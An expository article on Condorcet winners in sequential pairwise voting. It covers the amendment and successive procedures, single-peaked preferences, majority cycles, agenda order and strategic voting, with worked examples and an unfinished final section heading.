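# Condorcet winners in sequential pairwise voting: when the proposal that beats every rival is adopted

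## Pairwise majority votes and the proposal that beats every rival

A group that must pick one of several proposals can hold a series of two-way majority votes. Each vote eliminates at least one proposal, and the series ends when one remains. Voting theorists call this sequential pairwise voting, and legislatures use it often. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports 1,030 votes to amend and approve bills in the 112th US Congress, not counting those in committees.

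Much of the theory concerns the Condorcet winner, a proposal that a majority prefers to each of its rivals in one-on-one comparisons. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who wanted groups to compare their options in pairs and discovered that such comparisons sometimes produce no winner. The economist Duncan Black began the formal study of voting in sequence in 1948 with an account of how ordinary committees vote, and Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969) extended it to parliaments.

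With only two proposals, one wins a majority unless they tie. With three or more, a different group of voters can form the majority for each pair, so there may be no proposal that beats all the others.

### Nine voters and three budgets

Suppose a board of nine has to set next year's budget at a low (L), medium (M) or high (H) level. Each member ranks the three from best to worst:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
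|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | L | M | H |
| 3 | H | M | L |
| 1 | M | L | H |
| 1 | M | H | L |

One proposal *beats* another when more voters prefer it than prefer the other. The three members who want a high budget prefer M to L, as do the two whose favourite is M, so M beats L by 5 to 4. M beats H by 6 to 3, with the votes of those same two members and the four who want a low budget. L beats H by 5 to 4, because the member who ranks M first, L second and H third votes with the four who want a low budget. M beats both of its rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner.

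M is also the first choice of the fewest members. Four members like L best, three like H best, and two like M best. If each member voted for a favourite and the budget with the most votes won, the board would adopt L, although five of its nine members prefer M to L. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that with four proposals a Condorcet winner need not be anyone's first choice. In Miller's example, three voters have different first choices but all rank the fourth proposal second, so it beats each of the others by 2 to 1.

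The majority that prefers M to L is also largely different from the one that prefers M to H. The first has five members and the second has six, but only two members belong to both. With three or more options, the phrase "the majority" is misleading because each pair has its own majority. The definition also considers only how many members prefer each proposal, not how strongly. M beats L by 5 to 4 whether the four low-budget members dislike M mildly or detest it.

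A group can have at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other. To ensure that every pairwise vote has a winner, theorists usually assume, as Miller does, that the number of voters is odd, that nobody is indifferent between two proposals, and that nobody abstains. Real committees often ensure this with a tie-breaking rule, such as a casting vote for the chair.

### Majority cycles

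A winner for every pair does not guarantee a winner overall. The standard example needs only three voters and three proposals:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. So x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by 2 to 1. This is a majority cycle, and *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) uses the same pattern as its canonical case. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each one. Whichever proposal the three adopt, two of them prefer the same alternative to it.

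There is no Condorcet winner here, so no voting procedure can adopt one. We can learn how often this happens only from ballot data. But in one well-known kind of disagreement there is always a Condorcet winner, and the nine budget voters are an example.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

The three budgets, L, M and H, lie on a line in order of size. Every member of the board has a favourite point on that line and likes a budget less the further it lies from that point on either side. Black called such preferences single-peaked. A graph of how much a member likes each budget would have one peak and fall away from it.

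The condition does not restrict how a member ranks budgets on opposite sides of their peak. The two members whose favourite is M disagree about whether L or H is second best, but both have single-peaked preferences. With three budgets on this line, single-peakedness only rules out ranking the middle one last. This excludes two of the six possible rankings, L-H-M and H-L-M, and the board's members hold the other four.

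The preferences in the cycle, by contrast, do not fit on any line. Voter 1 ranks z last, voter 2 ranks x last, and voter 3 ranks y last, so whichever proposal is in the middle, some voter ranks it last.

Now line up the voters themselves by their favourites:

L, L, L, L, **M**, M, H, H, H

The fifth voter is the median voter, with four others on each side, and that voter's favourite is M. Black showed that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other proposal on the line.

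Let *m* be the median voter's favourite, and suppose a rival lies to its left. Everyone whose favourite is *m* or lies to the right of it prefers *m* to the rival, because *m* is either their peak or lies between the rival and their peak. This group includes the median voter and everybody further right, so it contains at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* voters, which is a majority. By the same argument, the median voter and everybody further left prefer *m* to any rival on its right.

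On the budget board, M's five votes against L come from the two M voters and the three H voters, and its six votes against H come from the two M voters and the four L voters. The argument doesn't depend on the preferences of the voters on the far side of *m* or on the number of proposals.

Preferences can fail to be single-peaked even when the proposals are amounts of one thing or positions running from left to right, where single-peakedness is a natural guess. Suppose the money is for a bridge, and the three high-budget members think half a bridge is worse than none, so their ranking becomes H, L, M. Now L beats M by 7 to 2 and still beats H by 5 to 4, which makes L the Condorcet winner. Yet the new rankings are not single-peaked on any line, since each budget is somebody's last choice. So single-peaked preferences are enough to guarantee a Condorcet winner, but they are not necessary for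 one.

A more serious limit is that Black's conclusion assumes the proposals lie on a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension. They show that, under further conditions, no rival can displace the average voter's favourite if doing so takes 64 percent of the votes rather than a simple majority.

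Dividing a fixed sum differs from deciding how much to spend, because every winning proposal belongs to a cycle in which each proposal loses to the next by majority vote. In Miller's example, three voters split ten units, and each wants as much as possible. If the shares start at 3, 3 and 4, the first two voters prefer 4, 4 and 2. The second and third voters prefer 2, 5 and 3 to that division. The first and third voters then prefer the original 3, 3 and 4, which completes the cycle.

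### Agendas and the two common procedures

The comparisons above describe people's preferences rather than actual votes. A real board never votes on every pair. It follows an *agenda*, a fixed sequence of votes that narrows the proposals to one. Theorists call an agenda binary if every vote is a choice between two sides, and they draw it as a tree. The tree starts at the first vote, has one branch for each result of a vote, and ends in single proposals.

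One of those proposals is usually the *status quo*, which is whatever stays in force if nothing replaces it. No one has to move it, so a parliament with a single bill before it already has two options, the bill and no bill. On the budget board, let L, this year's budget, be the status quo. One member moves H, and another moves an amendment that would cut H to M.

Under the *amendment procedure*, the group votes between two proposals, drops the loser, and pairs the winner with the next proposal until every proposal has been voted on. The board votes first on the amendment, which is in effect a choice between M and H, and then between the winner and the status quo.

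```
Vote 1: H or M?
├── H wins → Vote 2: H or L?
│            ├── H
│            └── L
└── M wins → Vote 2: M or L?
             ├── M
             └── L
```

Black's "ordinary committee procedure" has the same structure, but in practice the timing differs, as Miller explains. Black's committee votes as it goes along, choosing between a motion and an amendment before a further amendment comes up against the winner. A legislature collects its proposals beforehand and then votes on them in the reverse of the order in which members moved them, so the status quo, which was there first, comes last. Legislators also vote yes or no on a question ("Shall the amendment pass?"), while Black's committee chooses between two named motions, but the underlying choice is the same.

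Under the *successive procedure*, the group votes to accept or reject the proposals one at a time. It adopts the first to get a majority and stops voting. If every new proposal fails, the status quo remains.

```
Vote 1: adopt H?
├── yes → H
└── no  → Vote 2: adopt M?
          ├── yes → M
          └── no  → L
```

In the amendment tree, each vote removes exactly one proposal, so three proposals always take two votes and *m* proposals take *m* − 1. The first vote doesn't involve L, so L appears at the end of both branches. In the successive tree, a yes to H removes both M and L, so the board can finish after one vote. A no to H leaves M and L still to be decided between.

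Both procedures are widely used. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among the countries that use the amendment procedure, and Germany, Denmark, Hungary, Iceland and the Czech Republic among those that use the successive one. Older writers sometimes call them the Anglo-American and Euro-Latin procedures. Bredereck and colleagues note that the speaker or the government can set the voting order, or it can follow the order in which members submitted their proposals, or conventions such as putting the most extreme proposal first and the status quo last. The order H, M, L follows both of those conventions.

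### Truthful and strategic voting

The result depends on how people vote as well as on the agenda and their rankings. The theory mainly uses two assumptions about voting. Under *truthful voting* (called "sincere" in most of the literature), each person votes at each step for the side they prefer, without regard to later votes. Under *strategic voting* ("sophisticated" in the literature), each person votes at each step for the side that leads to the final result they prefer, given what will happen in later votes.

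The first definition needs a convention when a side contains several proposals, as the "no" side does in the first vote of the successive tree. Under Farquharson's convention, truthful voters look at the proposals a vote could eliminate and pick the side containing the one of these they like best. In the amendment procedure, they therefore vote for the proposal they prefer of the pair, and in the successive procedure they accept a proposal only if it is their favourite among those that remain. Miller mentions another convention for successive votes, under which voters accept any proposal they prefer to the status quo.

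If all nine board members vote truthfully, the board adopts M under both procedures. In the amendment procedure, M defeats H by 6 to 3 and then L by 5 to 4. In the successive procedure, H fails by 3 to 6 (or 4 to 5, on the other reading), and M then passes by 5 to 4.

However, the four members who want L can see from the amendment tree that L will lose the second vote if it faces M and win if it faces H. Suppose they vote for H in the first round, even though it is their last choice, while everybody else votes truthfully. H then beats M, the Condorcet winner, by 7 to 2, and L beats H by 5 to 4. The three high-budget members end up with their own last choice, so they might try to prevent this.

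M won under one order of voting when everyone voted truthfully, but four members could have stopped it if nobody else had responded. Does M always win a series of pairwise votes, whatever the order and procedure, and what must the voters do for that to happen?

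## The proof for truthful voters

Under the amendment procedure, truthful voters always adopt the Condorcet winner if there is one, whatever the order of the votes. Every proposal enters the voting, so the Condorcet winner does too. A majority prefers it to any rival, and truthful voters vote for what they prefer, so it wins its first vote. The loser drops out, and the Condorcet winner faces the next proposal, if any remain. It wins every later vote for the same reason, so it is adopted.

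The order changes only how many votes the Condorcet winner has to win. If there are *m* proposals and the Condorcet winner is in the first pair, it has to beat all *m* − 1 rivals. If it enters in place *k*, where *k* is 2 or more, it has to beat the one proposal left from the *k* − 1 before it and each of the *m* − *k* still to come, which makes *m* − *k* + 1 votes. With ten proposals, the Condorcet winner has to win nine votes if it is in the first pair and one if it enters last.

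The budget board has three proposals, so there are three possible orders, depending on which budget sits out the first vote:

| Sits out | First vote | Second vote | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | M beats H, 6–3 | M beats L, 5–4 | M |
| H | M beats L, 5–4 | M beats H, 6–3 | M |
| M | L beats H, 5–4 | M beats L, 5–4 | M |

The proof only requires voters to be truthful in votes that involve the Condorcet winner. In the last of the three orders, the board could toss a coin between L and H, and M would still win the second vote, by 5 to 4 or by 6 to 3. The four low-budget members in the earlier example broke this condition when they blocked M by voting for H against it. The proof doesn't cover voters who look ahead like this, so their case needs a different one.

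### Knockout brackets

The same argument works for any knockout bracket, in which losers drop out and winners meet. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) describes such a bracket as a tree with one candidate at the end of each branch. Two candidates meet wherever two branches join, and the winner moves on towards the root. (The agenda trees shown earlier run the other way, from the first vote out to the possible results.) The Condorcet winner starts at the end of some branch and wins at every join, so it reaches the root.

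The amendment procedure is the most lopsided bracket possible, since only one new proposal joins at each step. With eight proposals, a proposal in the first pair needs seven wins to be adopted, compared with three in a balanced bracket. The group votes seven times in either case.

Conversely, a proposal that wins under every bracket must be the Condorcet winner, because an organiser could knock out any other proposal by pairing it in the first round with a rival that beats it. Pini and colleagues define a Condorcet winner this way. Their voters can carry different weights, as shareholders do. The weights may change which proposal beats which, but the proof holds as long as each pair has a fixed winner. Pini and colleagues also consider groups that know only part of their members' rankings. In such a group, a proposal is certain to win under every bracket if the known preferences already give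 it a majority over each rival, and a computer can check this quickly.

All of this assumes that each vote is between two single proposals. In the successive procedure, each vote is instead between one proposal and all those that remain, so truthful voters can reject the Condorcet winner.

### Black's committee and Llull's chapter

Black assumed truthful voting in his 1948 paper, so a member choosing between two motions "votes in accordance with his valuation" (quoted in Vlek, *Duncan Black*, 2009). For his theory, he also supposed that the committee puts every motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that beats them all. This takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 votes for *m* motions. Ten motions would need 45 votes, compared with nine under the ordinary procedure.

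Black proved the median result under these assumptions. Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no motion that beats all the others, a situation Black thought "by no means exceptional". Vlek notes that a committee does not need the full set of votes if majority preferences are transitive, that is, if x beats z whenever x beats y and y beats z.

The result does not even require majority preferences to be transitive. In Miller's example, three voters all rank the same proposal second, and their three favourites form a majority cycle. The shared second choice still wins, whatever the order of voting.

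Black later suggested, in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), that a group adopt the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the proposal with the highest Borda score. A proposal gets no points from a voter who ranks it last, one point from a voter who ranks it second to last, and so on. Salvador Barberà and Bossert (2025) analyse this rule.

The committee procedure is more than six centuries older than Black's paper. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and poet, described it in Paris on 1 July 1299 as a way for a church chapter to elect an abbot, prior or bishop. According to *An electoral system*, the University of Augsburg's English translation of the text, the first two candidates stand and someone asks each seated member which one they prefer. The loser sits down and the winner stays standing to face the next candidate, until the list ends.

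Llull had earlier proposed comparing every pair of candidates and electing whoever won the most comparisons. With 16 candidates, this requires 120 comparisons, which Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, estimate would have taken 10 to 20 hours. The 1299 method requires 15, and Hägele and Pukelsheim think Llull wanted something simpler. Colomer (2019) suspects that ties were the real problem, because Llull had first proposed to break them by drawing lots, which the Church had banned for elections.

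Llull also tried to make people vote truthfully. The electors swear to choose the better person, and they answer openly in front of their colleagues, where a bad choice would disgrace them. But the text contains no proof that the method finds a candidate who would beat all the others. It also has no rule for ties, which Hägele and Pukelsheim call a fatal omission. The two candidates in each comparison don't vote, so in a chapter of ten the other eight could split evenly.

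They do give an example in which the method works. Six of nine members agree on a ranking of the whole chapter, with candidate f at the top. Candidate f enters fifth and beats c by only 4 to 3, because f and c are both among the six and neither can vote. Then f beats the remaining four candidates, for a total of five wins, which matches the formula *m* − *k* + 1 for nine candidates and fifth place.

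Nobody knows whether any chapter ever used the method. Drton, Hägele and colleagues (2001) say in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* that writers on elections before 1990 ignored Llull completely.

### The top cycle

If no proposal beats all the others, truthful voters still always adopt a member of the *top cycle*, the smallest set of proposals whose members all beat everything outside it. There is always a smallest such set because, of any two sets with this property, one contains the other. Otherwise each would have a member that the other lacked, and those two proposals would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

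When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. Otherwise the top cycle has at least three members, and they form a loop in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

Miller's proof that the result lies in the top cycle applies the survival argument to a set. The first member to enter beats any outsider it meets, and only another member can defeat it. Every remaining vote therefore includes a member, and a member wins the last one. Outsiders don't affect the result, wherever they come in the order.

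Any member can win, depending on the order in which the members are voted on. To make x win, the chair lists the loop starting from x, so that each proposal beats the next one on the list. After eliminating any outsiders, the chair introduces the members in reverse order. Each new entrant beats the one before it, and x enters last. In the three-voter cycle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, the chair first pairs z with y. The winner, y, then loses to x. In any cycle of three proposals, the one left out of the first vote wins.

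A proposal can win this way even if large majorities prefer most of its rivals. In an example from Colomer with five voters and five candidates, Y loses to V, W and X by 4 to 1 and beats only Z, by 3 to 2. But if the order is X, W, V, Z, Y, then W beats X, V beats W, Z beats V, and Y beats Z.

Miller has a worse case, in which the group adopts a proposal that everyone ranks below another one:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
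|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z | v |
| 2 | y | z | v | x |
| 3 | z | v | x | y |

All three voters prefer z to v. Suppose the order is z, y, x, v. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so z is eliminated. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so y is eliminated. Voters 2 and 3 prefer v to x, so the group adopts v. A different majority decided each vote, and the group never voted between z and v.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the vote can't adopt a proposal v if everyone prefers another proposal z, since no majority prefers anything else to the Condorcet winner. This can't happen with three proposals either. If everyone prefers z to v, any majority that prefers a third proposal to z also prefers it to v. So if the third proposal eliminates z, v can win only if a fourth proposal then eliminates the third.

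A balanced bracket rules out the worst result here. With four proposals, the winner must beat two others, and x and v each beat only one. Only y or z can win, depending on the first-round pairings.

### The advantage of entering late

Black observed that a motion has a better chance of winning the later it enters the voting. Niemi and Gretlein (1985) stated this as a theorem and proved it in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*.

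Moving a proposal later in the voting order never turns a win into a loss, although it can turn a loss into a win. Suppose a proposal that would win swaps places with the one just after it. Since it would have won from the earlier place, it beats the survivor of the votes before it and every proposal after it. From the later place, it first meets either that same survivor or the proposal it swapped with, and it beats both, so it still wins. A Condorcet winner gains nothing from a later place because it wins from any place.

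A proposal that enters last can still lose. If Miller's three voters take the proposals in the order x, v, y, z, then v beats x, y beats v, and y beats z. When there is no Condorcet winner, neither of the first two members of the top cycle to enter can win. To win, one of them would have to beat every other member, which would make it the Condorcet winner.

The best order for a chair who wants a particular result therefore depends on what the chair knows. According to Niemi and Gretlein, a chair who knows which proposals beat which should work out a specific order, which may not put the chair's favourite last. A chair who doesn't know should order the proposals from least to most preferred. Niemi and Rasch (1987), in *An extension of Black's theorem on voting orders to the successive procedure*, show that both Black's theorem and this later one also apply to the successive procedure if the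 focus shifts from majority to individual preferences.

Llull seems to have overlooked the advantage of a late place on the list. Hägele and Pukelsheim are not sure how the candidates were ordered, but some scholars think they were listed in the order they had joined the church, which would have given the newest member the best place.

### What the votes reveal

A committee usually can't tell from its own votes whether it has adopted a Condorcet winner. If the winning proposal was in the first pair, it has beaten every rival, so the votes prove that it is a Condorcet winner. If it entered later, in place *k*, it has beaten one earlier proposal and all the later ones, but the other *k* − 2 earlier proposals were eliminated before they could face it.

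Suppose the budget board votes first on L against H and then brings in M. L wins by 5 to 4, and M beats L by 5 to 4. M is the Condorcet winner, but the board has never voted on M against H. Now take a second board of nine with these rankings:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | L | H | M |
| 4 | H | M | L |
| 1 | M | L | H |

This board also prefers L to H by 5 to 4 and M to L by 5 to 4. Its minutes therefore look the same and it also adopts M, but eight of its nine members prefer H to M.

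A record of how each member voted wouldn't help. On both boards, four members vote for L twice, four vote for H and then M, and one votes for L and then M. The four who vote for L twice never have to choose between M and H, so their votes don't show that they prefer M on the first board and H on the second.

Other knowledge about the members can settle whether M beats H. If their preferences are single-peaked with M in the middle, nobody ranks M last, so the four who voted for L twice must prefer M to H. The member who voted for L over H and then M over L must also prefer M to H. Those five are a majority of the nine members, so M beats H. Without such knowledge, the committee would have to hold the missing votes.

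The votes can't reveal a majority cycle either, as Miller points out. To see one among three proposals, the committee would have to vote on all three pairs, but the loser of the first vote is eliminated.

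## Rules under which truthful voters can reject the Condorcet winner

The proof for truthful voters assumes that each vote is between two single proposals, a simple majority decides it, the same people vote every time, and the count reflects what they prefer. It also assumes that someone proposes the Condorcet winner, which is not certain when members choose what to put to the vote. If any of these conditions fails, the group can reject the Condorcet winner even if everyone votes truthfully.

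The budget board illustrates most of these failures. Of its nine members, four like L best, three like H best and two like M best, but M is the Condorcet winner because it beats L by 5 to 4 and H by 6 to 3.

### One proposal against all the rest

Suppose the board uses the successive procedure and votes first on M and then on H, with L as the status quo. Under Farquharson's convention, only the two members who like M best accept it, so it fails 2 to 7. H then fails 4 to 5, and L stays in force, although five of the nine members prefer M to L.

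Of the seven voters who reject M, four want L and three want H. Under the amendment procedure, M would face L and H in separate votes, and each group would vote for M against the other group's favourite.

Three voters are enough to produce this result. In an example from Bredereck and colleagues, the voters rank the proposals a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b, so a beats both b and c by 2 to 1. If a comes first on the list, only the voter who ranks it top accepts it, and b then beats c.

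With four proposals, the group can even keep a status quo that everyone ranks below the Condorcet winner. Here c is the Condorcet winner and q is the status quo:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | q | b |
| 2 | b | c | q | a |
| 3 | c | q | a | b |

If the group votes on the bills in the order c, a, b, only voter 3 accepts c, only voter 1 accepts a, and only voter 2 accepts b. Each bill fails by 1 to 2, so q remains, although all three voters prefer c to q. Under the amendment procedure, truthful voters would adopt c.

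Bredereck and colleagues point out that truthful voters are certain to adopt the Condorcet winner only if it is in one of the last two places on the list. To pass, a proposal needs a majority who prefer it to every later proposal. No proposal ahead of the Condorcet winner can get such a majority, because those voters would have to prefer it to the Condorcet winner, so voting always reaches the Condorcet winner. If it is last, it is the only proposal left. If it is second to last, a majority prefers it to the one remaining rival. If two or more rivals remain, it can fail, because a different majority may prefer it to each rival without any single majority preferring it to all of them.

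If ten proposals come up in random order, the Condorcet winner has a one in five chance of getting one of the two safe places. It can still win from an earlier place if enough voters like it best. Yang (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, notes that a proposal adopted from first place must be the Condorcet winner, although a Condorcet winner in first place may be rejected.

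The board's earlier order, H, M, L, put M second to last, so M was safe. Some other orders also make truthful voting safe when preferences are single-peaked.

### Two definitions of a truthful vote

Whether these failures occur depends on what counts as truthful voting. A member who ranks M second and votes against it is being optimistic, because their favourite may lose too. Under the other convention Miller describes, the five members who prefer M to the status quo, L, would accept M even if it were voted on first.

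But this convention can fail as well. Suppose H is the budget already in force, so that L and M are the new bills:

| Order of the bills | Members accept only their favourite | Members accept anything better than H |
|---|---|---|
| M, then L | M fails 2–7, L passes 5–4 | M passes 6–3 |
| L, then M | L fails 4–5, M passes 6–3 | L passes 5–4 |

The order that leads to M under one convention leads to L under the other. Farquharson's convention favors bills that come late. The alternative favors bills that come early, especially if the status quo is unpopular, because the group adopts the first bill that beats the status quo. Under the alternative, the Condorcet winner is sure to win if it comes first or is the status quo. Miller calls the procedure "quite erratic" under either convention and expects it to encourage strategic voting.

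Miller and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz argued in the journal *Public Choice* between 2008 and 2010 about how to define truthful voting. Their dispute began with how to label an agenda tree. Farquharson labels each branching point with all the proposals that could still win from there. Schwartz, following his earlier work with Peter Ordeshook, labels it with only the proposal nominally under consideration. Truthful voters compare the two labels in front of them and vote for the one they prefer.

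Under the amendment procedure, each vote is between two named proposals, so the labels are obvious. Under the successive procedure, a yes to M leads to M, but a no leaves several proposals possible, and the theorist must choose one as the label. If the label is the status quo, voters accept anything they prefer to it. If the label is the next bill on the list, they compare M with that bill instead.

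Miller argued in his first reply, *Agenda trees and sincere voting*, that Schwartz's trees do not adequately represent some common parliamentary agendas. He added in his second, *Agendas and Sincerity* (2010), that for some agendas there is no evident principle for choosing the label, so Schwartz's definition of a truthful vote is not always clear. Farquharson's trees avoid this problem and allow more than one definition. Schwartz answered that Farquharson's trees leave out real information about parliamentary procedure, and that Miller's assumptions exclude members who vote on principle.

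Horan observes in *Agendas with Priority* that the choice of tree makes no difference to strategic voters. They care only about the final outcome each side leads to. For truthful voters, neither kind of tree can settle which definition fits a parliament, because a member who accepts M as an improvement on the status quo and one who rejects it while waiting for L are both following their real preferences. We would have to see how the parliament's members vote.

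### Compatible amendments

The amendment procedure can also reject the Condorcet winner if a group can adopt two amendments together. Suppose a town council has a bill to build a park, an amendment to add a playground, and another to add a fence. There are five possible results, because the council can pass the bill with both amendments, either one alone, or neither, or it can reject the bill.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice | Fifth choice |
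|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | playground only | neither | both | fence only | no park |
| 2 | both | neither | playground only | fence only | no park |
| 3 | neither | playground only | both | fence only | no park |

The plain park, with neither addition, is the Condorcet winner. It beats the park with only a playground by 2 to 1, the park with both additions by 2 to 1, and the remaining options unanimously. The council votes on the playground, then on the fence, then on the bill:

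```
Vote 1: add the playground?
├── yes → Vote 2: add the fence?
│         ├── yes → Vote 3: both, or no park?
│         └── no  → Vote 3: playground only, or no park?
└── no  → Vote 2: add the fence?
          ├── yes → Vote 3: fence only, or no park?
          └── no  → Vote 3: neither, or no park?
```

"No park" remains possible whichever way the first vote goes, so under Farquharson's definition truthful voters ignore it and look for their favourite among the other four results. The favourites of voters 1 and 2 include the playground and voter 3's does not, so the playground passes by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 3 then reject the fence, and all three pass the bill. The council builds a park with an unfenced playground, although voters 2 and 3 both prefer the plain park.

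The plain park loses because voter 2 votes for the playground in the hope of getting a fence as well. Voter 2 prefers no playground to one without a fence, but cannot express this in the first vote. If the council voted on the fence first, voters 1 and 3 would reject it. Voter 2 would then join voter 3 in rejecting the playground, and the council would build the plain park.

Miller shows that the problem disappears if preferences are *separable*, meaning each voter's opinion of one amendment does not depend on whether the other passes. A voter's favourite version of the bill then contains exactly the amendments the voter likes. Truthful voters support those amendments and oppose the rest, so each amendment passes only if a majority likes it.

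When preferences are separable, truthful voting selects the Condorcet winner. Suppose the Condorcet winner is a version of the bill. A majority prefers it to the version that differs only in one amendment, so that majority wants the amendment included if the Condorcet winner includes it and left out otherwise. Because preferences are separable, these voters want the same thing whatever happens to the other amendment, and they vote accordingly. The same is true of each amendment, so the votes produce the Condorcet winner, which then beats rejection in the final vote. If rejection is itself the Condorcet winner, it beats whichever version of the bill reaches that vote.

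On the council, voters 2 and 3 both lack separable preferences, because each wants the playground only if there is a fence. Suppose instead that voter 2 wants each addition whether or not the other is built, and voter 3 opposes both regardless. A majority then supports the playground, and the park with only a playground becomes the Condorcet winner. The council adopts this plan whichever addition it votes on first.

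According to *Agendas in Legislative Decision-Making* (Horan, 2016), the US Congress follows the same pattern as the council when two amendments are compatible, voting on the first before it can take up the second. If they are incompatible, it can vote on one, then on the other if the first fails, and finally on the bill against the status quo. In effect, Congress chooses a version of the bill by the successive procedure, then holds one head-to-head vote between that version and the status quo.

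M could lose this way too. Suppose a bill sets the budget at L, rival amendments would change it to M or H, and everyone ranks having no budget last. If the amendment for M comes first, it fails 2 to 7. The amendment for H then fails 4 to 5, and the bill passes with L. Congress is a standard example of a body that uses the amendment procedure, but Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that its actual agendas often lack the form the theory assumes. The proof for truthful voters therefore covers fewer real votes than a list of countries using the amendment procedure would suggest.

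### Supermajorities

Suppose the nine-member board votes head to head, with L as the status quo, but its rules require six votes to change the budget. M beats every rival by simple majority, but it gets only five votes against L, so L remains in place with the support of four members.

Such a rule protects only the status quo. If H were in force, M could replace it with the six votes required. If M were in force, it would stay, because L would get only four votes against it and H only three. A supermajority rule can therefore block the adoption of a Condorcet winner but cannot remove one already in force.

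A Condorcet winner can also eliminate a proposal that would have passed. Take another board of nine, with status quo q and two new proposals, x and y:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x | y | q |
| 2 | y | x | q |
| 1 | y | q | x |
| 2 | q | x | y |
| 1 | q | y | x |

Here x beats both y and q by 5 to 4, while y beats q by 6 to 3. Suppose a simple majority chooses between x and y, but the winner needs six votes to replace q. Then x beats y but gets only five votes against q, so the board keeps q. If nobody had proposed x, y would have passed with six votes.

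A high enough supermajority threshold can prevent a group from replacing one proposal after another in a cycle, as in Caplin and Nalebuff's result about 64 percent majorities. But a higher threshold does not generally make the order of voting matter less. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) compares thresholds for the amendment and successive procedures, assuming strategic voters. It finds that simple majority gives the widest range of preferences for which neither procedure can be manipulated through the agenda.

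### Absences and ties

M needs the votes of all three high-budget members to beat L. If one of them is absent, the vote is 4 to 4, and L stays in force if motions fail on a tie. Some bodies require a majority of all members, present or not, and M would fail there too because it would have only four votes out of nine.

Among the eight members present, there is no Condorcet winner, because M and L tie. Yang calls a proposal a *weak Condorcet winner* if nothing beats it. There can be several, and here M and L both qualify. In Yang's version of the amendment procedure, the later proposal wins a tie, so the board adopts whichever of M and L comes later in the order. A weak Condorcet winner that comes last in the order always wins under both procedures. This favours the status quo, which usually comes last.

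If two high-budget members are away, L beats M by 4 to 3 and H by 5 to 2. L is then the Condorcet winner among the seven who vote, and the proof guarantees that they adopt it. The guarantee applies only to the members who vote, who may not be representative of the whole membership.

Even that guarantee fails if members come and go between votes. Suppose two high-budget members miss the first vote, in which L beats M by 4 to 3. They arrive before the second vote, between L and H, but two low-budget members have gone home by then, and H wins by 4 to 3. The board adopts H, which would lose to both other budgets if all nine members voted. The Condorcet winner was L among the seven members present for the first vote and M among the seven present for the second.

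The risk to a Condorcet winner depends on its narrowest margin. M leads L by one vote and H by three, so one absent supporter is enough for a tie with L, and three for a tie with H. A supporter who changes sides reduces the margin by two votes instead of one. An opponent can stop a Condorcet winner that comes first under the amendment procedure by finding the rival it beats by the fewest votes and keeping that many of the winner's supporters away. Yang lists this among the problems that a computer can solve quickly.

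### Mistakes

Truthful voters can also press the wrong button or misunderstand the question, and tellers can miscount. Suppose the Condorcet winner has a 0.95 probability of winning each contest, independently of the others. With ten proposals, it must win nine contests if it starts in the first pair, so its chance of being adopted is 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, compared with 95 percent if it enters last and faces only one contest.

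When voters make mistakes, a late place in the order helps even a Condorcet winner, because it has fewer contests to win. A balanced knockout bracket helps for the same reason. With eight proposals, a Condorcet winner in the first pair of the amendment procedure has a 70 percent chance of winning all seven of its contests, compared with an 86 percent chance of winning all three in a balanced bracket.

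A fixed 95 percent is a simplification, because mistakes are more likely to change the result of a close vote. Suppose each of the nine board members independently has a 5 percent chance of voting for the wrong side. M then beats H about 97 percent of the time, but it beats L, which it leads by one vote, only about 81 percent of the time. If M is in the first pair and has to beat both, the board adopts it about 79 percent of the time. If M enters last, this rises to about 84 percent, partly because L sometimes loses to H by mistake, and H is easier for M to beat.

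## Strategic voters who know each other's preferences

When the budget board voted on H against M and then on the winner against L, the four low-budget members could defeat M, the Condorcet winner, by voting for H in the first round. This assumes everyone else voted truthfully. Two of the four would have been enough, since H would still have beaten M by 5 to 4.

The three high-budget members can stop this by voting for M over H, their own favourite, in the first round. M then beats H by 5 to 4, even if all four low-budget members vote for H.

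| Who looks ahead | First vote | Second vote | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | M beats H, 6–3 | M beats L, 5–4 | M |
| Only the four low-budget members | H beats M, 7–2 | L beats H, 5–4 | L |
| Only the three high-budget members | M beats H, 9–0 | M beats L, 5–4 | M |
| Everybody | M beats H, 5–4 | M beats L, 5–4 | M |

So M wins if everyone votes truthfully and also if everyone votes strategically, but it can lose if only some members are strategic. The defence works only if all three high-budget members take part. If one of them votes for H instead, H wins the first vote by 5 to 4, and the board adopts L, that member's last choice.

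### Backward induction

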